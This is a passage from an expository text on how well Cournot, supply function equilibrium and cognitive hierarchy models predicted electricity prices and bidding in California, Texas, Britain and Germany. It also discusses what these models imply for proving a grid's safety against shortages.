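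The $4,829 price assumes that the utilities kept their plants, so it should not be read as a prediction of the crisis. The last row is closest to what happened, because it uses the sales that the utilities had announced by 1998, and the frozen retail price kept real elasticity very low. With those assumptions, the model's highest hourly price in June was $32, while the actual average for June 2000 was $120. The model was closer for September, with prices of $186 in the busiest hour and $58 in the 150th busiest, compared with an actual average of $115.

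The forecast therefore gave readers little reason to expect a crisis that began in June. The working-paper version of *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power* (1999) concluded that the risk of market power made deregulation less attractive, but that the results "do not suggest that deregulation would be a mistake". Borenstein and Bushnell did identify hydroelectric output and the elasticity of demand as two of the most important influences on prices, with a greater effect than the plant sales proposed at the time, and the crisis confirmed the importance of both.

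### How much of the error came from the inputs?

The forecast used summer gas prices of $2.31 per thousand cubic feet in northern California and $2.50 in the south. For June 2000, Joskow and Kahn (2001), in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, used $4.59 and $4.99 per million British thermal units. A thousand cubic feet of gas contains about a million British thermal units, so gas cost about twice as much as the forecast assumed.

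Interpolating between the six demand levels gives a forecast average of about $26 for June, with nearly all the gas plants sold. Doubling the cost of fuel would raise it to roughly $52. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak estimated a competitive price of $54 for June 2000, using the costs, outage rates and imports of the time. Their estimate also includes pollution permits, which had cost very little until that year. The wrong inputs therefore account for around $28 of the forecast's error, leaving about $66 that they don't explain.

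Part of that $66 also reflects changed market conditions rather than an error about behaviour. In August and September 2000, total demand was only 6% higher than a year earlier, but average imports had fallen from 6,764 to 3,627 MW, partly because dry weather had cut hydroelectric output in the north-west. California's own gas plants had to supply 10,007 MW on average, up from 5,690 MW. A Cournot company facing that much more residual demand raises its mark-up while following the same rule as before.

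Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak attribute 21% of the rise in spending between the two summers to higher production costs. Another 20% is extra profit that cheaper plants would have made even in a competitive market, because the last plant needed had become so expensive to run. They attribute the remaining 59% to market power, although they acknowledge that this includes confusion and bad judgement by sellers and the exchanges. For any given level of demand on the gas plants, late-summer mark-ups were much the same in 2000 as in 1998 and 1999. This suggests that the companies behaved as before, but that conditions that made this behaviour very profitable had become common.

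### Cournot with the right inputs

Puller tested this more directly by keeping the Cournot assumption but using recorded inputs instead of forecast ones. For 5–6 p.m. on each day from April 1998 to November 2000, he estimated how much more the competitive fringe would sell at a higher price, which gave him the residual demand facing the five large companies. He then calculated the competitive price, the Cournot price, and the *joint monopoly* price, which would maximise the five companies' combined profit.

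The Cournot model came close to actual prices despite its simple view of competition. On average, actual prices were $3.28 above the Cournot price, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were $16.22 above the competitive price and $52.03 below the joint monopoly price.

From June to August 2000, however, actual prices were $43 above Cournot on average. Those 92 days add about $4 to the average for the whole period, so prices on the remaining days must have been slightly below Cournot on average. The overall average error was small partly because these errors cancelled out. After August, prices returned to about the Cournot level, perhaps because the companies feared that regulators would step in. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak saw so little change in behaviour because they used only 7 August to 30 September of each year, in order to compare periods with the same price cap.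 That leaves out most of the months in which Puller found prices above Cournot.

The $43 matters because the Cournot price is the highest that a supply function equilibrium can support, as section 2 explained. Puller had no bid data, so he could not fit a supply function model. But if his inputs were right, no such model could have explained prices in the summer of 2000. His inputs were probably wrong, because he couldn't see forward contracts and many people in the market believed that Duke had sold some of its output forward in 2000. Any such contracts would lower the true Cournot price and widen the gap.

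Puller also estimated a *conduct parameter*, which is 0 for competitive behaviour, 1 for Cournot and 5 for five equal companies acting as one monopoly. It was 0.97 both from July 1998 to April 1999 and from then until November 2000, but 1.54 for June to November 2000 alone. The estimates for individual companies in those months ranged from 0.96 for AES to 2.39 for Dynegy, although the Dynegy figure is unreliable because the output data covered only 68% of its capacity.

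Several kinds of behaviour could produce an average of 1.54. Puller mentions partial tacit collusion, companies revising their beliefs about their rivals, and a mixture of non-equilibrium strategies. He considers these very hard to tell apart and advises against using his method to decide antitrust cases. A verifier would have the same difficulty, which matters because each explanation implies different future offers from the companies.

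The error in output is proportionally smaller than the error in price, but not negligible. Puller's estimates for June to November 2000 imply that a price 10% above Cournot corresponds to about 7% less output from the five companies. If they were producing 10,000 MW in total, the shortfall would be about 700 MW.

### How far the mark-up depends on the method

Puller could measure mark-ups because the plants had once belonged to regulated utilities, so their fuel efficiency was public. Economists studying other industries often have no cost data, so they infer costs and mark-ups together from how prices move when demand shifts. In *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models?*, Kim and Knittel (2004) tested this method on California by estimating mark-ups without the cost data and then comparing the estimates with the actual mark-ups.

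The index of market power is 0 under perfect competition, 1 under monopoly and 1/N for N equal Cournot companies. Its value calculated from real costs was about 0.07. The method without cost data gave 0.063, 0.162 or 0.226, depending on which of three standard equations represented the fringe's supply. Five equal Cournot companies would score 0.2, so economists using the same data could have reported either a nearly competitive market or one resembling a five-company Cournot market. The estimates made without cost data were also significantly higher in 2000 than before, while the index based on real costs hardly changed from year to year.

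Even the index based on real costs is hard to reconcile with Puller's result. A value of 0.07 corresponds to about 14 equal Cournot companies, not five. Part of the difference arises because Kim and Knittel used the whole day and Puller used one busy hour. Kim and Knittel also set the mark-up to zero in the 45% of hours when estimated cost was above the price. But their index for weekday afternoons was only 0.092, equivalent to about 11 companies. The finding that California was a Cournot market is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the hours chosen and on how one estimates residual demand.

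There is firmer evidence that the companies could raise prices on their own. Puller cites a 2003 study by Frank Wolak, which found that the residual demand facing individual companies in the real-time market gave them the potential for substantial market power without collusion. This finding doesn't show that they used all of that power.

### Why contracts mattered more than the number of companies

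*Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia, 2007) compared California with two eastern markets, New England and PJM, in the summer of 1999. By the usual index of concentration, California should have been the most competitive of the three, with a score of 620, compared with 850 for New England and nearly 1,400 for PJM.

The eastern companies, however, had already committed much of their output. In PJM, the utilities had kept their power stations and had to supply their own customers at fixed retail prices. In New England, many utilities had sold their plants but signed long-term supply contracts, often with the plants' new owners. Both arrangements reduce how much a company gains from a high wholesale price, as the forward contracts in section 2 did. The large private generators in California had almost no such commitments.

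The prices below are averages for weekdays between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. The fit scores cover all hours.

| Market | Output committed in advance | Actual price ($/MWh) | Cournot price with commitments ($/MWh) | Competitive price ($/MWh) | Fit of Cournot | Fit of competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | 43 | 45 | 35 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| New England | 50% | 55 | 55 | 42 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
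| PJM | 85% | 97 | 87 | 35 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

When Bushnell and colleagues left the commitments out, the Cournot model's predictions for the east were far off. In PJM, it predicted a price at the $1,000 cap whenever the demand facing the large companies exceeded half of installed capacity. Both versions of the model used the same rule for how companies behave, so a modeller who assumed the right kind of competition but didn't know about the commitments would have overestimated prices roughly tenfold in those hours. The commitments were public in 1999 because regulators had approved most of them during the transition to a market, but companies usually keep such information confidential (Section 1).

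Some New England companies had committed to supply more than they generated, so they stood to gain from low prices. In off-peak hours in September, the median actual price there was $25.55, below the estimated competitive price of $31.02. The Cournot model with commitments gave $27.21. It correctly predicted that these companies would run plants at a loss to push the price down, a kind of market power that is helpful from the operator's point of view.

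The measure behind California's scores of 0.94 and 0.92 gives almost any sensible guess a high score. Bushnell and colleagues divided the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared prices and subtracted the result from one. This compares a model's errors with those from always guessing zero, whereas the usual R² compares them with those from always guessing the average price. If the price is $30, $40 and $50 in three successive hours, guessing $40 every time scores 0.96 on this measure and zero on the usual one. California's scores mean that the typical error was about 24% of the typical price for Cournot and 28% for the competitive model, a small difference.

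The simulations also used information about the outcome that a forecaster would not have. For each hour, Bushnell and colleagues drew the residual demand curve through the actual price and output, which is a reasonable way to study the past.

They also tested which combination of the two simulated prices best explained the actual price in busy hours. For California, the best weights were 0.89 on the Cournot price and 0.13 on the competitive price, and the second was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In all three markets, the busy-hour data were consistent with Cournot and inconsistent with perfect competition. In California's quieter hours, the test rejected both models.

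Their demand curves can also be used to convert the average price errors into rough output errors. In California, the Cournot price of $45 implies that the large companies would produce about 250 MW less than they did, and the competitive price of $35 implies about 1,100 MW more. In PJM, the competitive model underestimated the price by $62 but overestimated output by only about 900 MW, because imports there responded so little to price. The competitive model's output error was larger in California, even though its price error was much smaller there.

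### Were the idle plants withheld or broken?

All these comparisons rely on prices as evidence of withholding. Joskow and Kahn also looked for withholding in the output of individual plants. In their first study, they found that prices in June, July and August 2000 were 90%, 56% and 36% above their competitive estimates, and that the large companies had left a good deal of capacity idle in hours when running it looked profitable. Southern California Edison, a utility that had been paying these prices, funded the work.

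Scott Harvey and William Hogan published a long critique in April 2001. According to Joskow and Kahn, Harvey and Hogan argued that uncertainty and the market's faulty design could explain what looked like withholding. An owner has to decide hours before knowing the price whether to start a plant, and a few profitable hours may not cover the cost of starting it. Plants also break down. If pollution rules limit how many hours a plant may run each year, its owner may sensibly save those hours for later.

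Joskow and Kahn accepted the last point and limited their revised study of idle plants to June, when owners could not have known that prices would stay high all summer. They also corrected their competitive estimates, with the following results (in dollars per megawatt-hour):

| Month in 2000 | Power Exchange price | Competitive estimate, Borenstein and colleagues | Competitive estimate, Joskow and Kahn's first study | Competitive estimate, Joskow and Kahn's revision |
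|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 47 | 40 | 47 | 59 |
| June | 120 | 54 | 63 | 77 |
| July | 106 | 59 | 68 | 60 |
| August | 166 | 76 | 122 | 81 |
| September | 115 | 77 | 104 | 83 |

From June to September, every estimate is below the actual price, so it is fairly certain that there was a gap, but its size is uncertain. The same two economists lowered their estimate for August by $41 within eight months by changing how they counted hydroelectric plants, imports, wind farms and reserves. That change is almost as large as the $43 gap Puller found between actual prices and the lower Cournot prices.

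Harvey and Hogan had used a unit called Alamitos 2 on 17 June to show that a plant could lose money on a day with high prices. Joskow and Kahn checked 660 cases, each a single unit on a single high-price day in June, and found that this was the only one that lost money. They concluded that start-up costs could not explain the idle capacity. They argued that if owners had found demand so hard to predict, some would have started plants and lost money much more often.

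This is good evidence against the simple version of the start-up argument, but weaker evidence against the version based on uncertainty. Joskow and Kahn included only days on which the price went above $120 for at least one hour. Most cases in which an owner started a plant hoping for a high price and didn't get one would fall on the days they excluded. Six of the seven least profitable cases in their sample fell on the two days with only one such hour. Demand forecasts could also be very wrong. By their own figures, demand on 19 July 2000 peaked at 42,610 MW against a forecast of 39,752 MW, a difference nearly as large as the capacity of Dynegy's entire gas-fired fleet.

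Breakdowns are harder still to judge. Joskow and Kahn note that an owner often has some choice about when to stop a plant for a minor fault, and that this choice can depend on what the plant would earn. They found more capacity out of service than expected from historical breakdown rates, but concede they can't prove that any particular breakdown was false. Their most persuasive evidence comes from Duke, which appeared to have sold 90% of its potential output in advance. In southern California, Duke produced proportionally more than Reliant, Dynegy and AES-Williams, and reported far fewer breakdowns than those three seemed to be claiming.

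Other critics objected to the whole approach. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* argues that a price above marginal cost is a poor sign of market power, because peak prices must also cover fixed costs. This is a fair objection to calling every mark-up an abuse, but it works less well against Puller, who measured mark-ups on units that were already running and had spare capacity. In about 22% of cases, a company left such capacity unused even though the price was more than $30 above its marginal cost. Roach complained in *Measuring Market Power in the U.S. Electricity Business* (2002) that federal regulators had "inappropriately used" market modelling in California to detect abuse and set price limits. Harvey and Hogan continued the argument in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California* (2001) and *Market Power and Market Simulations* (2002).

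Unlike a court, a grid operator mostly needs to know how many megawatts will be missing, not whether an idle plant was broken or withheld. The evidence about Duke counts against treating breakdowns as pure chance when estimating that shortfall. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak drew each unit's breakdowns at random and independently of the others when they calculated competitive prices. This is the right choice for a competitive benchmark, but it would be dangerous in a safety proof. In a grid of ten units, each with an independent 10% chance of being out of service, the chance of losing four or more at once is 1.3%. If high prices tempt every owner to declare more faults and the rate rises to 20%, that chance rises to 12%.

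### From prices to blackouts

None of these studies tested whether a model could predict a shortage. Puller's study comes closest to the hours that matter, but he took the units running each day as given. If a company shut down a whole unit, he left that unit out of his calculation of what the company could have produced. He defends this by citing Anjali Sheffrin of the Independent System Operator, who analyzed confidential bids. She found that all but one of the companies had exercised market power mainly by asking high prices for available plant, and had seldom shut it down. If so, the operator could still have bought most of the withheld capacity. But she was describing what the companies did in 2000, which Puller's model would not have predicted.

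Bushnell and colleagues accounted for breakdowns by reducing each unit's capacity by its average outage rate. A 300 MW unit that is out of service 10% of the time is modeled as one that always has 270 MW available. This makes estimates of average prices only slightly less accurate, but it leaves out the days when several large units fail together, which are the days a safety proof needs to cover.

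Signs of physical strain appeared well before the blackouts. Some customers had agreed to accept interruptions in return for cheaper electricity, and the utilities called on them once in 1999 and 20 times between January and October 2000. On 2 August 2000, these customers cut their demand by 2,190 MW, leaving about 790 MW that could still be interrupted. A price model cannot distinguish that day from one when the price was just as high but supplies were ample.

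Puller's data end in November 2000 and those of Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak end in October 2000, so neither dataset covers the blackouts of January and March 2001. Those blackouts came at a time of year that had previously looked safe. From December to April in each of the two preceding winters, the excess of prices over the competitive level accounted for less than 2% of wholesale spending, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model that assumed competitive behaviour would have fit those months well.

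The models also treated the boundary of the market as fixed. Late in 2000, some companies sold power to traders outside California, who sold it back into the state at prices above the cap, a practice called "megawatt laundering". Puller warns that this distorts his price and sales figures. It would also cause errors in a model that predicts local offers and imports separately, because a power station whose output was resold this way would appear to be withholding it while imports rose.

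Buyers also acted strategically, which the models left out. In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2001) found that large price differences emerged between the day-ahead and real-time markets starting in May 2000. They attributed these to rapid changes in market rules and conditions, including one buyer's attempt to force prices down. When a buyer moves purchases from the day-ahead market to the real-time market, its customers still use the same amount of electricity, but the grid operator may have to find much more of it at the last minute.

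The most serious omission was credit risk. Puller notes that by late 2000 the risk of not being paid may have raised the true cost of selling to the utilities, and that his cost figures leave it out. In the models, only the five large companies can withhold supply, and small independent plants under contract to the utilities are always available. Borenstein and Bushnell started from 8,279 MW of such capacity in their forecast, scaled it down for normal performance, and assumed that the rest would be available in every hour. But the owner of a small plant that always runs because its contract pays well has no reason to buy fuel once the utility stops paying.

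## Do individual companies bid as the models say?

Most of the California studies compared a model's price with the actual price. A model can get the price right while being wrong about what most companies offer, because the price depends mainly on the few offers close to the point where supply meets demand. Errors can also cancel out, so if one company offers 200 MW more than predicted and another offers 200 MW less, the predicted price may still be right.

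In Texas, a model seems to have predicted market prices well without predicting how most companies bid. The grid operator there buys last-minute changes in output through a balancing market. Sioshansi and Oren, in *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models*, report that a 2005 doctoral thesis by H. Niu predicted that market's prices with a straight-line SFE. When the operator needed extra power, actual prices were on average within 3.9% of the predictions. Niu modelled the four largest companies separately and grouped all the others as a fifth bidder. When Sioshansi and Oren looked at the companies one at a time, most of them bid very differently from the model.

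### The best-reply test

Bid data allow a more direct test. For a given company, a researcher subtracts the rivals' actual offers from demand to find the residual demand the company faced. The researcher then calculates the offer that would have earned the company the most and compares it with the offer the company made. By the rule in section 2, the best mark-up is the company's uncontracted output divided by the slope of its residual demand. The researcher calculates that slope from the rivals' recorded bids, without solving for an equilibrium.

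In a supply function equilibrium, every company's curve is a best reply to the others, so a company that fails this test is not bidding as the model predicts. The test doesn't require choosing among the model's many equilibria, since it applies to all of them. Passing is weaker evidence for the model, because a company's curve can be a best reply to rivals' curves that are not best replies themselves.

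Suppose a company has 400 MW of running plant with a marginal cost of $28/MWh, and no contracts. Its rivals' bids leave it a residual demand of 700 MW at $28, which falls by 100 MW for each extra dollar. Its best reply is to sell 350 MW at $31.50, for a profit of $1,225 an hour. If it offers only 35 MW, the price rises to $34.65, but the company earns $233 an hour, or 19% of the maximum.

Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used this share to score companies in Texas. They counted profit from the balancing market only, relative to what the company would have made by staying out:

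share captured = (actual profit − profit from staying out) / (best-reply profit − profit from staying out).

The companies' contracts were confidential, so Hortaçsu and Puller inferred them from the bids. A company should bid above marginal cost for quantities beyond its contracted quantity and below marginal cost for smaller ones, so its bid curve should cross its marginal cost curve at the contracted quantity. The method works even if a company gets the size of its mark-up wrong, as long as it understands when to bid above marginal cost and when to bid below it.

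### One company near the benchmark, and many far from it

Hortaçsu and Puller tested 35 companies between 6:00 and 6:15 p.m. on weekdays from September 2001, soon after the market opened, to January 2003. Plants that can change output quickly are usually running at that hour. Companies could offer to raise or cut their output from the level they had scheduled the day before. The volumes in the table include both.

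| Company | Share of possible profit captured | Average volume with best reply (MW) | Average actual volume (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 79% | 507 | 431 |
| Brownsville | 50% | 42 | 17 |
| City of Bryan | 45% | 56 | 30 |
| TXU | 39% | 441 | 133 |
| Calpine | 37% | 408 | 102 |
| City of Austin | 30% | 271 | 48 |
| City of San Antonio | 23% | 266 | 49 |
| Central Power and Light | 8% | 352 | 35 |
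| Guadalupe Power Partners | 6% | 396 | 12 |
| Frontera | 0% | 197 | 0 |

The median company captured 15% of its possible profit, and two would have done better to stay out of the market. Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that companies with large stakes bid close to the benchmark, but this mainly describes Reliant. TXU, the largest company in the state with 24% of capacity, captured less than half of its possible profit. Reliant captured 79%, or 70% if the calculation uses its rivals' actual stepped bids instead of a smoothed version.

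Nearly all the companies submitted bid curves that were too steep. They asked too much for extra output and would pay too little to cut it. Guadalupe, for example, had a unit that could raise or lower its output at a marginal cost of $28. In one auction, the company offered to raise output only at $33 or more and to lower it only at $11 or less.

Not knowing rivals' bids in advance explains very little of this. The operator published the combined bid curve two days later, so a company could subtract its own bids and see what its rivals had done. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what each company would have earned by replying to its rivals' bids from three days earlier. The average was $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for replying perfectly to rivals' bids from the same day. Following this simple rule would have significantly increased profits for every company except Reliant.

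Their preferred explanation is the cost of a trading desk. Someone in the market told them that even a basic one would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The balancing market handled only 2–5% of the state's electricity, so a small company could reasonably have concentrated on its long-term contracts. However, in a later study of 12 of the companies, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) estimated that best-reply bidding would earn between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out. They applied profits from one busy hour to the whole year, which probably makes these figures too high, but even the lowest is several times the annual running cost. The cost of a trading desk is a better explanation for the smallest companies than for Guadalupe or Central Power and Light.

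Sioshansi and Oren compared mark-ups instead of profits. Using all 24 hours of 340 days in 2002 and 2003, they divided each company's actual mark-up by its best-reply mark-up. The ratio is 1 for a best reply and 0 for an offer at cost. Reliant's ratio was between about 0.9 and 2.2 on most of its offers of extra power, but as high as 39 on its largest offers to cut output. Calpine's ratios reached the thirties, largely because of extreme bids in early 2002, when the market was a few months old. The City of Austin's ratios were between 24 and 34 on most of its offers of extra power, and some small companies had ratios in the thousands.

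The very large ratios exaggerate the deviations, because a small company faces a nearly flat residual demand and its best mark-up may be only a few cents. If its best mark-up is 5 cents and it charges $5 above cost, its ratio is 100. The direction of the deviations still agrees with what Hortaçsu and Puller found.

The two studies disagree about TXU. Hortaçsu and Puller found that it would cut output only at prices well below those in its best reply, so its mark-downs were too large. Sioshansi and Oren found that its mark-downs were mostly too small. The studies covered different hours and estimated TXU's contracts differently, because Sioshansi and Oren assumed that each company's day-ahead schedule equalled its contracted quantity. The best-reply test depends on an accurate estimate of the contracts, and in Texas nobody outside the company could check that estimate.

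Sioshansi and Oren then kept the small companies' bids as they were and solved for an SFE among only TXU, Reliant and Calpine, looking only at offers of extra power. They could not reject the hypothesis that the three were bidding as the model predicts, and concluded that an SFE can describe bidding well if it is applied only to strategic companies.

The estimates are too imprecise to support much confidence in this. Halfway along the three companies' offers, the estimated ratio was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.9 to 4.6. That interval includes the equilibrium value of 1, but also 0, which is perfect competition, and 4, which would be a mark-up four times too large. The interval includes 0 at every point listed, so the same data would also have failed to reject perfect competition. A verifier can't rely on an assumption just because a test this weak did not rule it out.

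### Are steep bids harmless?

Economists tend to judge the small companies' behaviour by how much money it wastes. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that production in the balancing market cost 27% more than it needed to, because the operator had to use expensive plants while cheaper ones stood unused. They attributed 81% of that waste to steep bids by companies outside the top six and 19% to market power. Missing data limited this calculation to 62 of 220 auctions, mostly from the first six months, so the exact split is uncertain.

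The steep bids did not raise small companies' profits, so they look like harmless mistakes. As section 1 explained, whether a company offers its capacity at a high price or not at all matters a great deal for the grid.

Texas companies did both. Hortaçsu and colleagues show a small company that had nearly 400 MW available from plants that were already running and offered only 35 MW. Some companies' curves were almost vertical, meaning that they offered the same small quantity at any plausible price. Sioshansi and Oren counted the hours in which a company offered only to cut its output, which the Texas rules required of everyone, and offered no extra power at all:

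| Company | Hours with no offer of extra power |
|---|---|
| Brazos Electric Power Cooperative | 97.3% |
| Mirant Wichita Falls | 86.8% |
| Hays Energy | 84.3% |
| Midlothian Energy | 71.6% |
| Lamar Power Partners | 41.7% |
| Calpine | 16.1% |
| Reliant | 0.2% |
| TXU | 0% |

Some of these companies may have had nothing to offer. Sioshansi and Oren found that a company was more likely to make no offer of extra power when its scheduled output had just risen, which suggests that some plants were already increasing output as fast as they could. Other plants make electricity as a by-product of industrial heat, and their owners don't want to disturb the main process. Companies also hold some capacity for separate reserve markets, although Hortaçsu and colleagues found that companies had much more spare capacity than the operator bought as reserve. So some of the capacity that companies didn't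 offer was probably unavailable, but nobody has measured how much.

This matters because equilibrium models usually treat small companies as a competitive fringe that offers everything at cost. In the invented market of section 1, the grid needed 450 MW from the large company to survive the loss of 150 MW of wind, assuming that the small companies offered all 100 MW of their diesel. If they offer none, the large company has to supply 550 MW but owns only 500 MW, so the grid is short of power even if the large company withholds nothing. A proof therefore needs a justified assumption about the small companies too, and Sioshansi and Oren warn that their behaviour can be the hardest to predict.

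The Texas studies mostly exclude the hours when the grid was under strain, so they can't settle whether these companies would have made additional offers during a price spike, or whether an operator with emergency powers would have ordered running plants to produce more. All three leave out periods when congested transmission lines split the market. Hortaçsu and colleagues ended their sample in January 2003 because an ice storm the next month disrupted the grid and the market. Hortaçsu and Puller, and the 2019 study, also count only running units, at the capacity their owners declared. If a company shut down a working unit or understated its capacity, the best-reply calculation would omit that capacity.

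### Replacing equilibrium with levels of reasoning

In an equilibrium model, every company works out its best offer equally well, so the model cannot explain why Reliant and Guadalupe bid so differently. Hortaçsu and colleagues replaced equilibrium with a *cognitive hierarchy*, a model that psychologists and economists had developed to explain how people play games in the laboratory.

A level-0 company does not think strategically, and in this model it offers exactly what it needs to meet its contracts, at any price. A level-1 company assumes that all its rivals are at level 0, a level-2 company assumes that they are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Each company above level 0 maximises its profit given its assumption about its rivals, but that assumption may be wrong, because the company always believes that they reason less deeply than it does.

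In the five-company market of section 2, suppose for simplicity that each company believes all its rivals are exactly one level below it, and that nobody has contracts. A level-1 company expects its rivals' output to stay fixed, which is the Cournot assumption, so its residual demand has a slope of 20. Its best reply is to offer 14.3 MW for each dollar above $30. A level-2 company expects its four rivals to bid that way, so it faces a slope of about 77. Higher levels follow in the same way.

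| Level | MW offered per dollar above $30 | Price if all five companies are at this level ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 155 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 96 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 86 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 84 |
| Straight-line SFE | 38.9 | 83 |

If all five companies are at level 1, the result is the Cournot price. Higher levels move the result towards the SFE, with most of the change in the first two or three steps. Low levels produce the steep curves seen in Texas. Each level gives one prediction, so a modeller does not have to choose among many equilibria.

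Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated the levels from 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. They modelled 12 companies, which together owned 66% of the state's capacity, and took the other companies' bids as given. In their model, a company's level follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, whose single parameter depends on the company's size. For each trial value of the effect of size, they calculated the bid curve each company would submit at each level from 0 to 20. They measured the distance between each curve and the company's actual bid, giving more weight to prices near the one that cleared the market, and averaged these distances using the probabilities of the levels. Their estimate is the effect of size that minimizes the total distance.

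This works only because the companies' marginal costs were known. Without cost data, one could choose costs that make almost any bid look like a best response.

Larger companies reasoned at higher levels. The smallest of the 12 had about a 50% chance of being at level 0, 35% at level 1 and 10% at level 2. Managers' training also had an effect, though a smaller one, so a new head of trading could change a company's bids even if its plants stayed the same.

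The model also did reasonably well on data left out of its estimation. Hortaçsu and colleagues re-estimated it without a two-month period in which a nuclear plant was out of service, then used it to predict the companies' profits during the outage. It predicted them better than a model in which every company makes its best reply. That model was fairly easy to beat, since most of these companies were already known to bid far from their best replies, but an outage is closer to what a grid operator worries about than an ordinary evening is.

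The model's results depend heavily on how level 0 is defined. Hortaçsu and colleagues chose their definition partly because the companies that earned the least bid that way. If level-0 companies offered at marginal cost instead, the model could never produce bids steeper than a best reply, and most of the Texas bids were steeper. The choice is sensible for Texas in 2002, but another market might need a different one. In a discussion of *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Pakes (2017) noted that the study had to rely on detailed, previously untested assumptions, but argued that economists had to start somewhere.

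For a safety proof, the most useful part of the model may be that it allows for a company offering nothing beyond its contracts. A standard equilibrium model leaves this possibility out, but a 50% chance is too large to ignore. The exact figure is less useful, because it comes from one early-evening hour on ordinary weekdays and the model assumes that a company's level never changes.

### England and Wales: errors in both directions

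The British market of the 1990s had two dominant companies, National Power and PowerGen, which at first owned 47% and 30% of capacity. *Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market*, the supply function study described in section 2, predicted high mark-ups, with large losses to the economy. Some people expected the two companies to undercut each other until prices were close to cost.

Wolfram (1999), in *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, found that prices were above marginal cost but well below what most models predicted. Wolfram suggested three reasons: the companies feared the regulator, wanted to discourage new competitors from building plants, and had sold much of their output under financial contracts. A supply function model can include contracts fairly easily, but fear of the regulator is much harder to write as an equation. Sweeting (2004), in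 *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000*, notes that in Wolfram's data, market power responded to the regulator's actions, but it responded less than expected to large changes in the share of output under contract. So contracts probably don't fully explain why prices were lower than predicted.

Overestimating the mark-up is usually the safer mistake for a grid, because the companies produce more than the model predicts. Sweeting found the opposite error in later years. Between 1995 and 2000, National Power and PowerGen sold or closed many plants while new companies entered, and their combined share of capacity fell from almost 65% to less than 30%. Static models predict lower mark-ups when there are more competitors, but the *Lerner index*, the mark-up as a fraction of the price, rose from 0.04 in 1995/96 to 0.33 in 1998/99.

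Sweeting ran a best-reply test on the two companies' bids for Wednesdays. The full set of possible bids was too large to search, so the test used 15 alternatives, in which a company scaled its price bids down by up to 50% or up by up to 100%. For each alternative, a simplified copy of the operator's scheduling program recalculated prices, output and profits. Because the test covered so few alternatives, a company could pass it even if a more complicated bid would have earned more.

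If 70% of output was under contract, National Power's and PowerGen's bids in 1995 and most of 1996 were roughly consistent with best replies, particularly PowerGen's. From late 1996 both companies bid too high, and until 2000 each could have earned more by producing roughly 1,000 to 2,400 MW more, the output of two to four large coal units. In 1998/99, National Power was giving up about £464,000 a day. Sweeting suggests that the companies were tacitly colluding or keeping prices high to get better terms in their next contracts, and a static model includes neither motive.

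The result depends heavily on the contracts. When Sweeting assumed that there were none, the conclusion reversed, and the companies appeared to have bid too low before 1997 and mostly close to their best replies afterwards. Public evidence pointed to contract cover of as much as 90%, so the result that accounts for contracts is much more believable. But someone with the same bids and no information about contracts could have certified the model for the later years, when it was wrong.

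Even the good match in 1995 and 1996 may be partly a coincidence, because the two companies may have bid low to stay under a price cap, at a level that happened to be near their best reply. They had promised the regulator to keep average prices below the cap until April 1996, and prices in both years covered by the promise were within 1% of the cap. Their behaviour changed soon after the promise expired.

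The operator could still have called on the 1,000 to 2,400 MW in an emergency, because the companies had declared this capacity available but priced it too high to be used. Sweeting took each plant's declared availability as given, so the test doesn't cover plants that the companies declared unavailable. Declaring plants unavailable was a way to raise capacity payments in that market, as section 2 described.

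The test is more reliable when a company's contracts are known. Sweeting cites Frank Wolak's work on an Australian generator, whose bids were roughly consistent with maximizing profit given its contract cover. Wolak got the contract data from the company itself, according to Hortaçsu and Puller. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one company, in a market where prices were close to cost.

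### Germany: two models with the same fit

Willems and colleagues had no bids from individual companies in Germany, so they compared Cournot and SFE models with market prices from January and February 2006. They tried 40 versions of each model, varying the contracts, the response of small suppliers to price and, for the SFE, the choice of equilibrium. They scored each version by R², the share of price variation it explained.

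| Assumption or result | Best Cournot version | Best SFE version |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold forward in fixed amounts | 30% | None |
| Share of remaining sales under contracts that follow output | 22% | None |
| Small suppliers' response to price | None | None |
| Choice of equilibrium | Only one available | From the middle of the range |
| R² | 0.825 | 0.836 |

The two scores are almost identical, but one model assumes that the four large German companies had sold 30% of their capacity forward and the other assumes they had sold none, so they cannot both be right. The fit depended greatly on such assumptions. One Cournot version without contracts scored −1.50, much worse than guessing the average price every hour. Willems and colleagues chose and scored the versions on the same two months, so 0.825 and 0.836 show how well the models could be made to fit those months, and might not hold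 for March.

Prices alone were not enough to tell whether the SFE or the Cournot model was right, but real contract data would have helped. If the companies had sold 30% of their capacity forward, the best SFE would have scored 0.703, clearly below the Cournot model's 0.825. If they had sold none forward, the best Cournot version would have scored 0.692, against 0.836 for the SFE.

The models fit equally well, so Willems and colleagues recommended the Cournot model for short-term work because it is easier to extend. That is reasonable advice for estimating prices, but the equal fit is a serious problem for a safety proof.

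Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of a shortage is acceptable if the companies bid as the SFE predicts, and someone defends that assumption by citing the SFE's R² of 0.836. The price record supports a Cournot model almost as well, and, as section 2 showed, the two models can agree on price and output but disagree about whether the operator could buy more power in an emergency. The price record therefore gives no reason to trust the SFE over the Cournot model when it predicts that the operator could.

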